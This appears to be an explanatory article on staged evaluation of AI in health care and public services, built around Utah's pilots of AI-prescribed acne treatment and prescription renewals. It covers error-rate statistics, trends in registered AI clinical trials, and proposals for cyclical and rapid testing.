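According to some accounts, the second stage ends at the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it covers roughly the next 500 patients (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

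An earlier Utah pilot shows that people can disagree about who should decide whether a trial continues. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal. The board can only advise, while the AI policy office can change or cancel the pilot. The department offered to review the data with the board, including how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

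Utah's permission also may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, pointed out in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### What 100 clean cases would prove

If the physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions without changing any, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 300 of 10,000 users might get the wrong treatment. Another 500 unchanged prescriptions would lower the limit to 0.5%, or 50 people in 10,000.

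Rare errors could easily go undetected in all three stages. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 cases, and a 55% chance of not appearing in the first 600. Suppose the app then issues 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20 of them. The error would happen about once every five weeks, and the physician would see one in ten of those cases. On average she would take 50 weeks to find the first one, nearly as long as the whole pilot, unless a patient complained sooner.

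The AI is unlikely to get through the first stage without a disagreement. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is 96%, the physician should expect about four disagreements in 100 prescriptions, and the chance of none is less than 2%. The rule for leaving the first stage therefore has to specify how many disagreements are acceptable and how serious they may be. Reviewers in the Doctronic pilot score each disagreement for risk, and the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far have rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

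Fadul says that Nolla had already tested more than 10,000 cases, so 100 more add very little to the estimate of how often clinicians agree with the AI. They are useful mainly because they are live, and live patients may take worse photographs than those in the test or forget to mention an allergy. If such problems raised the rate of disagreement from 4% to 15%, the first 100 cases would almost certainly reveal the increase.

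But the physician and the AI can agree on the wrong prescription. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it, so for at least some patients she should choose a treatment before seeing it. Topical acne treatments also take weeks to work, so the pilot could reach its second stage before anyone knows whether the first 100 patients' skin has improved.

Doctronic has to meet a stricter condition. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from another law firm, Dinsmore, reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers check a sample of about 10% after that. If none of the 250 has an error, the error rate for that class is unlikely to be above about 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another.

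### Where 8,532 clinical studies stand

Few medical AI systems have reached the last stage in registered research. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) analysed 8,532 studies of AI on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical research, up to the end of April 2026.

| Stage | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation, on data from the past | 3,259 | 38% |
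| Silent evaluation, on live data | 1,802 | 21% |
| Decision-support trial, in which clinicians or patients receive the advice | 3,368 | 39% |
| Routine part of care | 97 | 1% |
| Semi-autonomous operation | 6 | Under 0.1% |

The figure of 97 is the total minus the other figures. The count in the last row is too low. A separate count by degree of autonomy includes 184 studies of systems that adjust treatment without a person approving each change, and Rokach considers that count more reliable. About 130 of these studies concern automatic insulin delivery for people with diabetes, a task with a clear target and a signal that a device can measure continuously.

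In 59% of the studies, then, the AI could not affect anyone's care. Even the trials that affect care are often small. Across all the studies, the median number of participants is 193, and 35% have fewer than 100. Fewer than a third are randomised.

The table is a snapshot that doesn't follow any system from one stage to the next, so the drop from 3,368 decision-support trials to 97 studies of routine use isn't a failure rate. Hospitals can also adopt software without registering a study, and Rokach notes that they often do so with language models. The labels call for some caution too, because an AI model assigned them from the register's descriptions. They put 1,994 studies in ear, nose and throat medicine and only 1,295 in cancer, a surprising result that suggests some labels are wrong.

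### Learning from early use

One objection to gates is that only real use exposes the failures that matter, so developers should release systems early and learn from what happens. OpenAI has long used this argument to defend releasing its models in steps, which it calls iterative deployment. The Utah Department of Commerce similarly presents its 12-month pilots as a way to collect data on real-world effects before it makes policy. The objection has some support, since neither the blurred photographs in Thai clinics nor Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes showed up in earlier results.

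This is a good argument for early use on a small scale. Suppose a system fails 3% of its users. Releasing it to 100 people would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem and would harm about three of them. Releasing it to 1.6 million people, the number FarmerChat serves, would reveal the problem with near certainty but harm 48,000. A larger release helps to expose rare failures, but the developer should fix the common ones first.

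People also learn nothing from failures during early use if they don't record them. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that companies send monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes they have observed. If a patient gives up on a useless cream and deletes the app, the company may not observe that outcome. Without a comparison group, the reports also can't show whether patients did better than they would have with an ordinary cream from a pharmacy.

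### Trials that finish too late

A supplier may replace its model within months, before a randomised trial that may take years is finished. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* reports that some people working on social programmes want to abandon such trials. The British study of medical chatbots illustrates their complaint, because the models it tested were already old when it was published.

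Some results still apply after the model is replaced, such as the chest X-ray trial's finding that most of the wait for a diagnosis came after the X-ray report. The playbook also recommends that researchers test a single frozen version, or a few clearly labelled versions, so readers know which model the result applies to. This is harder for customers who use a model over the internet, because the supplier can withdraw the frozen version before the trial ends.

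IDinsight's own answer is to run one slow trial and then quick tests. A team would first make sure the model and the product work, and wait until the product is reasonably stable. It would then run an impact evaluation, comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. After that, it would compare each new version with the current one by randomly assigning users to one or the other, which software companies call an A/B test. If the final outcome takes too long to measure, the team would use a proxy that the original trial had linked to better test scores, such as how often pupils practise.

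These quick tests can miss changes in how much a tool helps. Suppose the original trial finds that an AI tutor raises scores by five points, and two later versions each add one point. The total gain is seven points only if nothing else has changed. If schools have improved their ordinary lessons, pupils without the tutor may have caught up, and an A/B test would not show this because every pupil in it has the tutor. A proxy such as the amount of practice can also mislead, because a version that gives away the answers may lead pupils to practise more but learn less.

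IDinsight admits that these assumptions are strong and hold less well over time. It recommends a new trial when the users, the alternative to the tool, or the product has changed substantially, or when the novelty has worn off.

### A loop instead of a line

IDinsight describes its sequence as more cyclical than the original four levels, and others also object to a linear sequence that ends. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-stage loop. Evaluators start by asking the people around a system what they want and fear. People at a school, for example, might worry that teachers and pupils will let a chatbot think for them. Evaluators turn that worry into something they can observe, such as how often teachers use the chatbot's material without reviewing it. They then test for it, report back and continue to monitor it, and use what they learn to shape the next round.

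The people who developed the four levels largely agree. The Center for Global Development writes that even a successful impact trial is "no end state" for the team that builds a product, because expanding to a new country brings new crops and languages. After a disappointing trial, the team goes back through the levels to find where the problem arose.

Even when testing is a repeating cycle, somebody still has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. The practical disagreement is about how much testing to repeat. If the benefits office corrects a heading in its template, a clerk can look at a few letters. If the supplier changes the model, the office should repeat its test on old letters. If the office wants the agent to handle disability payments as well, it needs a new trial, because the letters and claimants will be different.

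### Systems without a single use

A program that finds lung cancer on a scan does one task, so researchers can count how often it is right. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that this approach doesn't suit a general-purpose model, which may face thousands of tasks, too many to run a trial for each.

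They propose choosing and testing the uses that matter most. They call each one a critical user journey, meaning a kind of user, a goal and the steps towards it. In one example, a member of the public types in a list of symptoms, and the main danger is that the model misses a sign of an emergency. In another, a doctor has the model summarise a patient's notes, and the main danger is a mistake or an omission. Developers and clinicians would agree on separate pass marks for each application, based on its risks, and keep monitoring it after release.

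This works well for an organisation that uses a general model for a narrow purpose. Nolla's system can't improvise a treatment, so Utah can test it much as it would test a specialised program. It works less well for a public chatbot. If the chosen journeys covered 90% of a million health conversations a day, 100,000 a day would still fall outside them. The company could have clinicians grade a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protections. This would test the model on what people actually ask, but only after they have received the answers. For uses that could do serious harm, the company can instead have the model decline such requests until someone has tested it on them.

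### The cost of waiting

The people who run the Utah pilots stress the harm patients suffer without AI. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says AI matters most when it gives people care they would otherwise go without. Boyd points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Fadul adds that dermatologists would have more time for melanoma if they saw fewer routine acne cases.

Whether these drawbacks justify skipping a trial depends on how soon people would notice that a system was harmful. Suppose 10,000 people a month would use a new health tool. It has a 70% chance of helping 200 of them each month and a 30% chance of harming 100. Assume that one harm cancels one benefit. The table gives the expected net number of people the tool helps over five years.

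| Decision | Net number helped |
|---|---|
| Wait six months for a trial, then drop the tool if it is harmful | 7,560 |
| Start now and never notice the harm | 6,600 |
| Start now and notice the harm after three months | 8,310 |

Waiting to deploy a tool is better than starting at once if the harm would stay hidden, but worse if ordinary use would soon expose it. A missed eye disease can stay hidden for a year or more, so a health service has good reason to wait. A scheduling tool that double-books appointments will draw complaints on the first day.

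Staged use can also reduce the harm caused by waiting. Nolla's first 100 patients received treatment during the first stage, though the company had to commit a physician's time to the extra caution. The argument about delay is therefore stronger against a rule that forbids all use until a trial ends than against one that requires supervision at the start.

### Shortening and merging the stages

An organisation can often combine a trial with a gradual roll-out. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, suggests choosing at random who gets access first. If the benefits office had ten branches and could train only five at a time, it could draw lots to decide which five would start in January and which in April. Comparing the two groups from January to March would show the agent's early effects without delaying the roll-out. But the comparison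 would end in April, so it could not show whether clerks lose their skills over two years. Ten branches might also be too few to detect a small effect.

When everyone already has access to the tool, the same guidance suggests encouraging or training a random half of the users to use it. This works only if the encouragement or training changes how much people use the tool.

The guidance also recommends matching the amount of testing to the risk and to how much there is to learn. A tool whose output a user can easily check and undo needs little testing before use. Supervised live use can replace part of the earlier testing if a professional approves every output and has the information to spot a mistake. An acne photograph may give a physician enough information, but to check a summary of a 300-page case file she would have to read the file.

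Where good records exist, tests on past cases are the hardest stage to justify skipping, because they cost little and put nobody at risk. A comparison group is also difficult to replace when people would recover, or find another job, without the tool. A claim about rare errors requires the same number of cases whatever the deadline. For example, claiming an error rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 cases without an error. A health service can reach that number sooner by involving more clinics, or it can start with a weaker claim while a physician continues to check every prescription.
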